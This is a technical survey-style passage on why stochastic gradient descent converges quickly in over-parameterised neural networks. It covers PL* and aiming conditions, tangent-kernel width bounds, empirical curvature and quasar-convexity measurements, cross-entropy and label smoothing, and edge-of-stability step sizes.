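Liu, Zhu and Belkin conclude that convexity is the wrong framework for over-parameterised models and propose PL* instead. They expect PL* to hold at most points because λ is zero only where the n output gradients are linearly dependent, and such points typically form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the weight space. For a million weights and a thousand examples, that is 999,001 fewer dimensions. But λ could still be tiny elsewhere, which would make the linear rate too slow to matter.

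For wide networks with smooth activations, they prove a lower bound in three steps.

1. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of K at w_0, and suppose that every ∇²u_i has norm at most h in a ball of radius R around w_0. Moving within the ball then changes each output gradient by at most hR.
2. If the vector of all n outputs changes at most G times as fast as the weights, K changes by at most 2G√n·hR. No eigenvalue can change by more than this.
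3. In a network with L hidden layers, h is of order R^{3L}/√m, up to logarithms. So λ stays above any chosen value below λ_0 if the width is of order nR^{6L+2}/(λ_0 − λ)².

If the ball around the initial weights is large enough, with a radius of order 1/λ, it contains a solution, and gradient descent reaches that solution at a linear rate.

The proof uses a nearly constant kernel, but PL* can also hold when the kernel changes and the network is far from linear in its weights. For example, applying a non-linear function σ to the output can make the kernel change during training even in a very wide network, because the slope of σ changes with the output. If the absolute value of that slope is always at least ρ, λ is at least ρ² times its value without σ. Similarly, if one network feeds into another, the smallest eigenvalue of the combined kernel is at least that of the second network's own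 kernel.

### Whether "convex-like" is a fair description

The formula for the second derivatives also limits how non-convex the loss can be. The curvature of F is at least −h√(2F(w)), because the average absolute error is at most √(2F(w)). In a wide, smooth network, h is of order 1/√m on a ball of fixed radius, so this bound gets closer to zero as the width m grows and as the loss falls. The loss of such a network is "almost convex" in the sense that any negative curvature is small, though the loss is not convex on any ball around a solution.

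PL* alone constrains the shape of the loss much less. The parabola loss satisfies PL everywhere, yet its curvature at (0, s) becomes arbitrarily negative as s grows. Karimi and colleagues list the criticism that PL functions are "basically" strongly convex, and agree that they behave that way along gradient paths. Gradient descent follows such a path, so the comparison with convexity predicts its speed well. SGD leaves the path at every step, and PL guarantees SGD only the slower rate, with κκ̄ in place of κ. For SGD, the useful similarity to a convex problem is the aiming condition.

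### Aiming in wide networks

A nearly linear network satisfies aiming almost automatically. Let w_p be the nearest minimiser to w and d the distance between them. If the output were exactly linear, ⟨∇u_i(w), w − w_p⟩ would equal u_i(w) − u_i(w_p), which is r_i. With second derivatives of norm at most h, it differs from r_i by at most hd²/2. Multiplying by r_i and averaging gives

⟨∇F(w), w − w_p⟩ ≥ 2F(w) − (hd²/2)·√(2F(w))

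Quadratic growth with constant μ implies d ≤ √(2F(w)/μ). Substituting this bound for one factor of d shows that aiming holds with θ = 2 − hd/√μ. As the width grows, h goes to zero and θ approaches 2, its value for least squares.

Liu and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2023 for fully connected networks with l layers, smooth activations and a linear output layer. Let μ_0 be the PL constant at the initial weights w_0. If the width is of order n·r^{6l+2}/μ_0² up to logarithms, and r is at least of order 1/√μ_0, then with high probability aiming holds with θ = 1 and quadratic growth holds with constant μ_0/2 on the ball of radius r around w_0. SGD can then use a step size that does not shrink with μ_0 and needs about (1/μ_0)·log(1/ε) steps, up to constants and a term for the failure probability.

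Since β is of constant order here, SGD needs on the order of κ steps to reduce the loss by a factor of e, and each step computes one component gradient. SGD therefore has its usual advantage over full gradient descent, which the 2018 theorem did not establish.

The proof that SGD stays in the ball uses a second condition: the negative gradient must point roughly towards every minimiser in the ball, with an error that shrinks as the width grows. Adding up the step lengths instead would have required r to be larger by a factor of 1/μ_0.

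Even so, the required width is enormous. As in over-parameterised least squares, μ_0 is at most of order 1/n, so r is at least of order √n, and the factor r^{6l+2} alone is at least n^{3l+1}. This factor grows exponentially with depth. For 1,000 examples and 10 layers it is 10⁹³, slightly more than the entire width in the 2018 theorem. The radius must also grow like one over the failure probability, so making failure ten times less likely multiplies the width by 10⁶² when l = 10. Running SGD several times from the same starting point and discarding the runs that have a high loss on a small random batch avoids this extra width.

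### Features that barely move

The small weight changes that make training easy to analyse also limit what the network learns. In the 90° example with 10,000 neurons, each active neuron's weight vector moves by only 0.02 to 0.03, while its length is typically a little over 1. The hidden layer therefore responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before training. Training has found a new linear combination of the features ∇u(w_0; x), which the random initial weights had already fixed. Researchers call this *lazy training*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives it as an example of a theory that may explain convergence at large width but not how networks learn features.

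Networks outside the lazy regime can learn things that no fixed kernel can. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that a network in their regime generalises at least as well as its tangent kernel, but they cite follow-up work on three-layer residual networks with a learning guarantee that provably no kernel method can match. If practical networks depend on this kind of learning, a proof that relies on a fixed kernel describes a different training process, even if the loss curves look alike.

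The required widths raise the same doubt. Some proofs require 10⁴⁰ or even 10⁹² neurons to keep the weights where the linearisation is accurate. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, write that earlier proofs for wide networks "essentially linearize the problem by extremely large widths". In such a proof, the linear rate comes from the least-squares problem, and most of the proof shows that training the network resembles solving that problem.

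### Weaker assumptions about width

An and Lu replace the width requirement with a condition on the starting point. If PL* holds with constant μ on a ball of radius R around w_0, steepest descent travels at most √(2F(w_0)/μ) before it reaches zero loss, and the condition requires this distance to be less than R. They prove that SGD stays near w_0 and converges at a linear rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the initial loss is small enough for the chosen δ. The loss must be smooth, and the noise must shrink with the loss, as it does when the component losses share a minimiser. The step size is proportional to μ, so the rate is the slow one for PL.

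They also assume that the loss stays above some positive value in an outer shell of the ball, which is hard to reconcile with over-parameterisation. Least squares with more weights than examples violates this assumption, because its solutions form a line, plane or larger flat set that passes through the shell whenever it enters the ball's interior. Their example of a suitable finite-width network, taken from work by Sourav Chatterjee, needs at least as many input dimensions as training examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels each, so the example allows at most 784 training images.

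*From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) keeps the tangent kernel but doesn't assume that the width is large compared with the number of examples. It assumes that K/n has smallest eigenvalue μ_0 > 0 at the initial weights and changes at most C times as fast as the weights on a region of radius r. If Cr is less than μ_0, PL* holds on the region with constant μ_0 − Cr, and full-batch gradient descent converges linearly as long as it stays inside. The theorem assumes that it does, and an earlier result by the same group guarantees this only for a decreasing step size. The theorem covers only squared loss and doesn't extend to SGD.

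Aich and colleagues checked these assumptions on a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. On 100 of the 11,982 images, the smallest eigenvalue of the scaled kernel fell from 0.079 to 0.062 and then stayed level. Between steps 20 and 200, the gap between the loss and its final value shrank by about 1.5% per step.

The theorem guarantees a much slower decrease than the experiment showed. Adding examples to a kernel matrix can only lower its smallest eigenvalue, so for all 11,982 images the scaled eigenvalue is at most 100 · 0.062/11,982, or about 0.0005. At the experiment's step size of 0.001, the guaranteed decrease is at most 0.00005% per step, about 30,000 times slower than observed. The final loss was 0.049, so the run stopped before the slowest directions mattered. The experiment supports the claim that the kernel stays positive,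 but the smallest eigenvalue does not explain the speed of training.

With 1,024 neurons per layer and the same step size, the weights left the region and ended 1.87 away from their starting point. Halving the step size reduced this distance to 0.158. The smallest eigenvalue roughly doubled with each doubling of width from 128 to 512. The largest curvature probably grew as well, which would make a fixed step size too large at some width.

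### Weaker assumptions about the loss and the activation

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, reaches zero only when the network's outputs are infinite if each label gives probability 1 to a single class. Driving the loss to zero therefore eventually takes the weights out of any ball around w_0, however wide the network is. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this by stopping once the network classifies every training example correctly, which takes a finite number of steps.

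Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that a wide network stays close to its linearisation throughout training if the loss includes a penalty proportional to the squared distance from w_0, or if the targets give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing. In both cases the difference between the network and its linearisation falls like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

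With smoothed targets, the component losses in SGD can still share a minimiser, since a network that outputs exactly the target probabilities minimises every loss at once. The penalty usually removes the shared minimiser, because each example pulls the weights away from w_0 in its own direction. Plenk and colleagues study gradient flow, which uses the full gradient and has no sampling noise, so their proofs do not depend on whether the losses share a minimiser. The proofs still need smooth activations and a very large width.

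Proofs for smooth activations do not carry over directly to ReLU networks, because they rely on the Hessian ∇²u_i. Liu, Zhu and Belkin believe that their results also hold for ReLU but do not prove it. The finite-width theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues does cover ReLU, but with the m^{−1/6} error.

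## What measurements on trained networks show

The theorems for wide networks require widths that no real network has, so they cannot explain why SGD is fast on ordinary ones. But researchers can measure many of the quantities in the proofs while a network trains, including the size of the sampling noise, the curvature of the loss and the direction of the gradient relative to a solution. Much of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and uses image classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

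### Speed per step and the size of the noise

Liu and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST. They used a step size of 0.1 for both full gradient descent and mini-batch SGD. The two methods reached almost the same training loss after the same number of steps, even when the batches were small.

Comparing the loss of SGD with that of gradient descent tests whether the sampling noise dies out. Early in a run, SGD should roughly keep pace either way. Later, if the examples had no shared minimiser, SGD's loss would level off at the noise floor while gradient descent's kept falling. On this network SGD kept pace, as the theory predicts under interpolation.

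Liu and colleagues also found that the ranges of step sizes at which SGD and gradient descent converge differ by only a factor of 20. The proof for SGD under PL allows a step κ times smaller than the 1/β̄ of gradient descent. In a nearly linear network κ is at least n, so on the full MNIST training set the proof would require steps tens of thousands of times smaller. The proof based on aiming allows a step of about 1/β, which is smaller than 1/β̄ by a factor of only β/β̄. For the Gaussian kernel on MNIST that factor was about 7, the same order of magnitude as 20. PL may well hold for this network, but SGD converges on it with much larger steps than the PL proof allows.

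In another experiment, they trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with cross-entropy loss, a batch size of 512 and a step size of 0.1. Every 100 epochs they computed the ratio of the average squared component gradient to the squared full gradient. The strong growth condition requires this ratio to stay below a constant ρ, but the ratio rose almost linearly throughout the run.

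With strong growth and PL, each step multiplies the expected loss gap by at most 1 − 1/(ρκ̄), so the guarantee weakens as ρ grows. If ρ equals a·t after t steps, for some constant a, the product of these factors over T steps falls only like T^(−1/(aκ̄)), which is sublinear. Strong growth therefore cannot explain a linear rate on a network like this one.

The ratio may rise because fewer and fewer examples contribute to the loss. If only one example out of n has a non-zero gradient, the full gradient is 1/n of that example's gradient, and the ratio is n. A classifier that is confident about most of its training images comes close to this. The noise bound in the proofs of fast convergence, 2β(F(w) − F*), can still hold, because it bounds the component gradients in terms of the loss rather than the full gradient.

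### Curvature along the training path

Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the weights that SGD visits in ordinary training. They used VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and ResNets, whose layers have shortcut connections around them, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each plot shows the loss as the weights move along the gradient and along the direction in which the loss curves downwards most. The loss falls clearly along the negative gradient, and moving along the negatively curved direction reduces it little further. This agrees with their theorem, in which gradient steps alone bring the loss to zero, although these networks are far narrower than it requires.

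However, the plots give little information about the convergence rate. Any smooth function decreases at first along its negative gradient, and they do not give the ratio of ‖∇F‖² to F, which would show whether PL holds and with what constant.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports experiments from 2022 that measured the curvature of the loss for a SIREN network on a regression task and for several CIFAR-10 classifiers, including a ResNet and versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was negative almost throughout training, but small in magnitude compared with the largest. Yunis also took pairs of possible SGD updates from the same weights and checked whether the loss was convex on the line between them. The probability that it was convex stayed close to 1 throughout training.

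The formula for the Hessian of a squared loss predicts this near-certain convexity between updates. The line between two updates runs along the difference of two batch gradients, and each batch gradient is a combination of the output gradients ∇u_i. The first sum in the formula acts in these directions and never contributes downward curvature. The measurement therefore shows that SGD's noise mostly moves the weights in directions where the loss curves upwards. Negative curvature can still exist in the many other directions.

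Whether that negative curvature is small enough for a convergence proof depends on its size relative to μ, not β̄. If κ̄ is 10,000, a curvature of −β̄/100 is 100 times larger than μ in magnitude, even though it is small next to the largest eigenvalue. Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2018) compared the negative curvature with μ in *Stagewise Training Accelerates Convergence of Testing Error Over SGD*. One of their theorems assumes that the curvature is nowhere below −ρ, with ρ at most μ/4. They estimated the most negative eigenvalue at several points while training ResNets with 20 and 56 layers and a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concluded that the assumption does not seem to hold. The estimates are for networks with the smooth activation ELU, because the numerical method did not converge with ReLU.

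Yunis also looked for convexity on a much larger scale, by training one network for a while, then copying it and continuing each copy with its own random order of the data. If the copies separate late enough, almost every random weighted average of their final weights has a lower training loss than the nearest of those final weights. Random perturbations of the final weights almost always have a higher loss. The required separation point is still early in training, often before the loss has halved. The distances between the final weights are of the same order as the distance that training covers, so the result is not confined to a tiny region. With over 300 copies of LeNet, the low-loss region extended in about as many directions as that number of points can span.

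This region looks convex, but Liu, Zhu and Belkin proved that an over-parameterised loss is generally not convex around a minimiser. The two findings are compatible if the final weights are not exact minimisers. In the two-loss example, the average of several SGD endpoints lies closer to the minimum than a typical endpoint does. If the same happens in these networks, some noise remains at the end of training. Several of the networks also misclassified some of their training examples, which suggests that their final weights were not exact minimisers.

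Other measurements are evidence against a single convex basin. Yunis cites Jonathan Frankle (2020) and Tiffany Vlaar and Frankle (2022), who found that the loss can rise steeply on the straight line between weights from early in training and the final weights, forming a barrier that a convex loss would not have. Yunis also found no change in either measure of local convexity at the point after which separate copies of a network end up in the same region, so these measures do not show the network entering a convex basin.

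PL* and aiming do not require low loss along straight lines, so they are compatible with these barriers. Quasar-convexity towards the final weights cannot hold at every point of a line with a barrier, because if it did, the loss would never rise on the way to those weights. It may still hold at every point that SGD visits.

Networks that start from different random weights usually end with different trained weights. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on 50,000 MNIST images from 75 starting points each. They used SGD with batches of 64 and, for comparison, a quasi-Newton method, which uses full gradients and an estimate of the curvature. They then searched for curved paths of low loss between solutions. The barriers between SGD solutions were lower than those between quasi-Newton solutions,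 but the quasi-Newton method reached a considerably lower training loss. The fully connected network has 42,200 weights, fewer than the number of training images, so the theory of over-parameterised models does not guarantee that SGD will reach the lowest loss here.

### Whether the gradient points towards the solution

Under PL alone the known guarantee for SGD is slow, and the fast one adds a condition on the direction of the gradient. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, tested such a condition on a smoothed version of the loss. Let y_t = w_t − η∇F(w_t) be the point that a full gradient step would reach, and let ω_t be the noise in the sampled gradient. SGD moves to y_t − ηω_t, and the next full-gradient step from there leads to

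y_{t+1} = y_t − ηω_t − η∇F(y_t − ηω_t)

On average over the noise, y_t moves along the negative gradient of E[F(y − ηω_t)], which is F blurred by the noise. Blurring removes narrow dips, so SGD can pass over sharp local minima that would trap gradient descent. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the blurred loss satisfies the restricted secant inequality with respect to a single point w*, a property they call one-point strong convexity. They report that this holds along the SGD path for modern networks with real mini-batch noise.

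But their theorem does not give the linear rate, because it bounds the noise by a constant r that does not shrink with the loss. With probability at least ½, SGD gets within a squared distance of order ηr²/c of w*, where c is the constant in the inequality, and stays about that close. This distance is the noise floor of the classical theory. If the losses share a minimiser, both the noise and the blurring fade near it. The negative gradient of F itself must then point towards w*.

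Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*, tested star-convexity, which is quasar-convexity with ζ = 1. They trained a fully connected network and variants of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and Inception, until the training loss was close to zero. They used cross-entropy, a constant step size and batches of 128, and left out momentum, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation so as to observe SGD alone. Let w_T be the final weights, f_t the loss on the batch at step t and g_t its gradient. For each epoch they added up the terms

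f_t(w_t) − f_t(w_T) − ⟨g_t, w_t − w_T⟩

If the batch losses are star-convex towards w_T, no term in the sum is positive. On MNIST the sum was negative in every epoch for all three networks. On CIFAR-10 it was negative only after the first several epochs, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a more complex loss surface. The training loss fluctuated in the CIFAR-10 runs, but the distance to w_T fell with each epoch.

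Zhou and colleagues prove that if these sums are never positive for some shared minimiser and η is below 1/β, the distance to that minimiser never grows from one epoch to the next, but their theorem gives no convergence rate. It also assumes a shared minimiser at finite weights, which cross-entropy usually lacks, so w_T is only a proxy for one. A second theorem shows that SGD converges to a global minimiser, but it requires the inequality to hold at every step for every minimiser of the sampled loss. Those minimisers typically form a large surface, so no experiment can check the inequality for all of them.

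Yuan and colleagues evaluated the full loss F at 200 points along each run, taking the weights after 200,000 steps as w*. They divided ⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ by the loss gap F(w_t) − F(w*) to get the quasar-convexity constant. Averaged over five runs, it was above 1 for their networks on both CIFAR data sets, while convexity guarantees only that it is at least 1. They also divided the loss gap by the squared distance to w* and found values far below 1. They present this as a check of PL, but it measures quadratic growth, which is a weaker condition. Using w* instead of the nearest minimiser can only make the estimated growth smaller.

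These results favour a step size that does not shrink with μ, as in the proof based on aiming. But the theorem that Yuan and colleagues apply allows the noise to stay constant and needs on the order of 1/ε steps.

*No Wrong Turns* (2023) describes the geometry of training paths as simple and studies it through the restricted secant inequality and the error bound. Two ratios are enough for a linear rate here. If every sampled gradient g satisfies ⟨g, w − w*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − w*‖² and ‖g‖ ≤ L‖w − w*‖, then one step gives

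‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖w_t − w*‖²

At η = μ/L², the factor is 1 − μ²/L². The calculation doesn't assume convexity or average over the draws, so measuring both ratios during training would test the linear rate directly if w* is a suitable reference point.

### The reference point is the run's own endpoint

In practice w* is usually the point where the same run ended. Martínez-Rubio (2025), in *Smooth Quasar-Convex Optimization with Constraints*, accordingly describes networks as quasar-convex along the training path "with respect to the reached solution". This choice makes a favourable angle partly automatic. With a constant step size, the displacement from the endpoint is the sum of all the remaining steps:

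w_t − w_T = η(g_t + g_{t+1} + … + g_{T−1})

The gradient g_t is itself part of this sum, so the inner product ⟨g_t, w_t − w_T⟩ always contains the positive term η‖g_t‖². Adding the one-step expansion of the squared distance over the whole run gives

Σ⟨g_t, w_t − w_T⟩ = ‖w_0 − w_T‖²/(2η) + (η/2)·Σ‖g_t‖²

The right side is positive for every loss function and every sequence of gradients, even if the gradients are pure noise.

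If each g_t points in a random direction with length G, and there are far more weights than steps, the g_t are almost perpendicular to one another. Since w_t − w_T is η times the sum of g_t through g_{T−1}, ⟨g_t, w_t − w_T⟩ is about ηG² at every step. The distance to the endpoint is about ηG√(T − t), which falls steadily until the run ends. A random walk therefore approaches its own endpoint as reliably as the networks of Zhou and colleagues did. It also satisfies the restricted secant inequality with a ratio of about 1/(η(T − t)), which is 0.001 when η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps remain. A measured ratio supports the theory only if it is well above this baseline.

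The endpoint can even look like a good solution when it is not a minimiser. In the earlier example with derivative w(w − 2)²/(w² + 1), gradient descent can get stuck near 2, far from the minimum at 0. If 2 is the reference point, the quasar-convexity ratio is close to 3 near the end of the run, which is better than the value of 2 for a quadratic. This particular problem does not affect the results of Zhou and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues, because their runs end with a loss close to zero.

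The comparison with the loss gap does carry information, since a random walk on an arbitrary loss need not pass it. But for plain SGD, the identity turns the star-convexity test over a whole run into a statement about the loss curve. The run passes if the average gap between f_t(w_t) and f_t(w_T) is at most

‖w_0 − w_T‖²/(2ηT) + (η/2)·(average of ‖g_t‖²)

If the weights end at a distance of 10 from their start after 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, the first term is 0.05. Whether the run passes the test depends on how fast the loss fell, how far the weights moved and how large the gradients were, not on the shape of the loss away from the path. Passing therefore shows little more than that training was fast, which is what star-convexity is supposed to explain.

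The proofs fix w* before the random draws, so that the average of ∇f_i(w_t) is ∇F(w_t). But the endpoint w_T depends on the draws from step t onwards, so given w_T, the gradients are no longer independent samples around ∇F.

A fairer reference point would be the endpoint of a second run that starts from the same weights and draws different batches, like the copies in Yunis's experiment. The low loss between the copies' endpoints suggests that the gradients of one copy would often point towards the endpoint of another, at least if the copies separate late enough in training. The loss barriers between early and late weights suggest that this agreement may be much weaker at the start of training.

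### Whether the conditions predict how training goes

A condition can hold along the path of a successful training run without helping to predict which runs will succeed. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) tested how well common assumptions explain modern optimisers, using measurements that closely track the quantities a convergence proof has to control. Every assumption they tested, including typical bounds on the Hessian, failed to capture optimisation performance reliably. Martínez-Rubio cites the same paper, along with papers by Kleinberg and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, as evidence that networks look quasar-convex along the training path. Both readings can be right, because a run that makes good progress tends to satisfy a condition measured against its own endpoint, whatever caused the progress.

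Yunis also tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in a transformer for language modelling, VGG for image classification, a UNet for image generation and an LSTM for speech recognition. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular values grew fastest. The effective rank, which is high when the singular values are of similar size and low when a few dominate, fell in nearly all of the matrices.

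The widespread fall in effective rank means that training took these networks well outside the region that the 2018 theorem covers, where the weights stay close to their random starting point. No singular value can change by more than the norm of the change in its matrix, so the singular values would hardly move within that region. Part of the fall comes from weight decay, which made it larger in every architecture, and three of the four networks used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, instead of SGD. In some of the smaller networks, the middle layers had a lower effective rank after training on true labels than on random ones, while the theorem for wide networks gives the same guarantee for both.

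## Where the explanation does not apply

Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, has no minimiser w* at finite weights when the model can classify the data perfectly, so proofs that track the distance to w* do not apply.

### Cross-entropy on separable data

For a single weight w, the cross-entropy of one positive example with input 1 is f(w) = log(1 + exp(−w)). When w is large, the loss and the length of its gradient are both close to exp(−w), so half the squared gradient is about f(w)²/2. PL requires this to be at least μf(w) for a fixed μ > 0, which is impossible for all w because μ can be at most about f(w)/2. That limit is about 5·10⁻⁴ at a loss of 10⁻³ and 5·10⁻⁷ at a loss of 10⁻⁶.

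Gradient descent adds η/(1 + exp(w)) to w at each step. For large w, this raises exp(w) by about η, so after T steps exp(w) is about ηT and the loss is about 1/(ηT). With η = 1, the loss reaches 10⁻³ after about a thousand steps and 10⁻⁶ after about a million, when w is only 13.8.

The slowdown comes from a lack of curvature, not from sampling noise. When inputs have length at most 1, the gradient of each component loss has norm at most the value of that loss, so the noise dies out as the model improves.

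The convex proof still works if some other point u takes the place of w*. With w_0 = 0 and η = 1/(2β), the average expected loss over T steps is at most

2F(u) + 2β‖u‖²/T

Suppose some unit vector separates two classes with a margin of at least γ. Multiplying that vector by log(T)/γ gives a u with F(u) ≤ 1/T, so the bound is of order log²T/(γ²T). *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for SGD with any number of classes, any batch size and any constant step size. That bound is on the lowest expected loss reached so far.

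The slow rate is partly due to the constant step size. Since the second derivative shrinks along with the loss, a step of size 1/f(w) is safe when w is large. Each such step adds about 1 to w and so divides the loss by about e, which is a linear rate. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves nearly linear rates for gradient descent and SGD with step sizes that adapt to the local smoothness in this way.

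For wide networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended their 2018 theorem to any smooth loss. The rate depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. The step counts in the table omit logarithms and a factor polynomial in n and L.

| Loss as a function of the outputs | Steps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PL with constant c | log(1/ε)/(cδ²) | loss gap of ε |
| Convex | 1/(εδ²) | loss gap of ε |
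| Non-convex | 1/(ε²δ²) | gradient of length ε with respect to the outputs |
| Cross-entropy | 1/δ² | 100% training accuracy |

The third row is for SGD and the others are for gradient descent, though similar bounds hold for SGD. In the second row the required width also grows with log(1/ε).

The last row has no ε because perfect accuracy requires only a moderately small loss. If the cross-entropy summed over all examples is below ¼, each example's loss is below ¼, and the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 78%. With the target loss fixed at ¼, the 1/ε in the convex row is a constant. This guarantee does not cover how fast the loss falls afterwards.

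Label smoothing restores the finite minimiser. In the one-weight example, changing the target probability from 1 to 0.95 puts the minimiser at w = log 19, or about 2.9, where the curvature is 0.0475. With a target of 0.999, the minimiser moves out to 6.9 and the curvature falls to 0.001. Correspondingly, the theorem of Plenk and colleagues for smoothed labels requires a wider network as the PL constant of the loss shrinks.

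They also trained a four-layer network to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With ordinary labels, the tangent kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it converged, but to a value clearly different from its initial one. A penalty of strength 0.01 on the distance from the initial weights kept it almost constant, even at a fairly small width. The kernel explanation of the linear rate therefore fits a modified version of cross-entropy training better than ordinary training.

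### Models that do not fit their data

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. For logistic regression, this makes the objective strongly convex with constant λ and gives it a unique finite minimiser. Gradient descent then needs on the order of log(1/ε)/λ steps (*Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, 2025). For SGD, however, weight decay usually removes the minimiser shared by the losses on individual examples.

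For two positive examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weight decay λ = 0.001, the minimiser of the average loss is about (4.67, 4.67), where the cross-entropy is 0.009. The two component gradients there are (−0.0047, 0.0047) and its negative, so σ*² is about 4.4·10⁻⁵. With η = 1, the strongly convex bound on the squared distance to the minimiser falls at a linear rate until it reaches about 0.2% of the starting value. Getting closer requires smaller steps, and convergence slows to the 1/T rate. Mild weight decay therefore ends the linear phase late in this example.

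A wide enough network can memorise wrong labels, so they need not prevent interpolation. Interpolation fails when the model is too small to memorise them, or when the same input appears with different labels. If 5% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random and the model cannot distinguish those examples from the rest, the average cross-entropy cannot fall below about 0.2.

Data augmentation mainly makes the fitting problem larger. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image by up to four pixels in each direction gives 81 versions, and mirroring doubles this to 162, so the 50,000 training images become 8.1 million examples. Their labels do not conflict, so a large enough model can still fit them all. But versions that differ by a one-pixel shift are nearly identical, so the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is small. Over-parameterised least squares has a condition number of at least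 n, so the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows at least 162-fold if the model fits every version.

For language models, a counting argument limits how low the training loss can go. These models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The total cross-entropy, measured in bits, is the length of a code for the text that a reader who has the model could decode. By Shannon's source coding theorem, this length plus the size of the model cannot on average be less than the entropy of the text, which is the amount of information in it that no rule can predict. If the text has H bits of entropy per token, then on average

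loss per token ≥ H − (bits in the weights)/(number of tokens)

A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.6 trillion bits, so if it trains on 10 trillion tokens, memorisation can lower its loss by at most 0.16 bits per token. If the entropy of the text is 2 bits per token, the training loss cannot fall below 1.84 bits per token, however long training continues.

With a loss this far from zero, σ*² is generally not zero either, and the bound for convex losses is 1/T + σ*/√T. The slower second term can dominate once the loss gap falls to a few multiples of the best loss F(w*). A model that assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens starts at a loss of 16.6 bits, so the fast phase may end while the model is still poor. A model trained on each passage about once also gets a fresh random loss at every step, as in the coin argument, so the lower bounds of order 1/ε and 1/ε² apply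 to the corresponding classes of convex functions. The argument for a linear rate does not apply to language models, although these lower bounds do not prove that their training is sublinear, because their losses are not convex.

### Steps too large for the proofs

The proofs for smooth losses also limit the step size to some fraction of 1/β or less. Smoothness guarantees that a full gradient step lowers the loss by at least

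η(1 − β̄η/2)‖∇F(w)‖²

This guarantee no longer holds once η reaches 2/β̄. On a quadratic loss, training itself fails with larger steps, because each step overshoots by more than the last, as in the long valley of the first section.

Neural networks nevertheless train at this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, a 2021 paper, found that the largest curvature in full-batch training often settles at about 2/η. The loss then rises and falls from step to step but still decreases over longer periods.

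In over-parameterised models, the step size η also limits which minimisers gradient descent can reach. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, show that gradient descent can settle only near minimisers where the largest curvature is at most 2/η. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minimisers form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². With η = ½ the limit is 4. Gradient descent that starts at (2.5, 0.41) is almost on the curve, but the curvature there is 6.4. The error w₁w₂ − 1 changes sign and roughly doubles at each step, so after six steps the loss has risen from 0.0003 to 2.1. The weights then move away, and within 20 steps they are close to (−1, −1), where the curvature is 2.

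Whether SGD converges at a given step size depends on the curvature of the individual losses, not the curvature of their average F. For example, the losses ½(w₁ − 1)² and ½(w₂ + 1)² each have curvature 1 in the weight they depend on, but their average has curvature ½ in both directions. With step size η = 3, full gradient descent halves the error at every step, while SGD doubles the error in whichever weight it updates and diverges.

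*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) uses *batch sharpness*, the curvature of the mini-batch loss along the mini-batch gradient. It proves that SGD is unstable if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, even when the largest curvature of F is below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured both quantities with η = 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. With batches of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183. The largest curvature of F was about 200, only about 4% lower than the 208 under full-batch gradient descent.

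SGD can also converge at step sizes where full gradient descent diverges. Let the two losses be 0.45w² and 2w², with curvatures 0.9 and 4, and let η = 1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by −1.45. Each step of SGD multiplies it by 0.1 or −3 with equal probability, so one step on each loss shrinks w to 30% of its size. After 20 steps, a typical run has reduced w by a factor of more than 100,000. But the expected squared distance to the minimum, which the earlier proofs use, grows about 4.5-fold per step because a few runs draw the second loss unusually often.

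Chemnitz and colleagues generalise this criterion using the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average logarithm of the factor by which a step stretches a small error. SGD can settle near a typical interpolating minimiser if the exponent is negative, but not if it is positive. In the example, the exponent is ½ log 0.3, or about −0.6. The result is local, and they call applying it to concrete training runs highly non-trivial.

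The most complete theorems for SGD with large steps concern cross-entropy on separable data. There, the curvature and the noise both shrink with the loss, so any fixed step size becomes stable once the loss is low enough. Emmanouilidis and colleagues proved in their June paper that SGD reaches this stable region. An unlucky batch can push it out, but it returns, and such exits become rarer as the loss falls.

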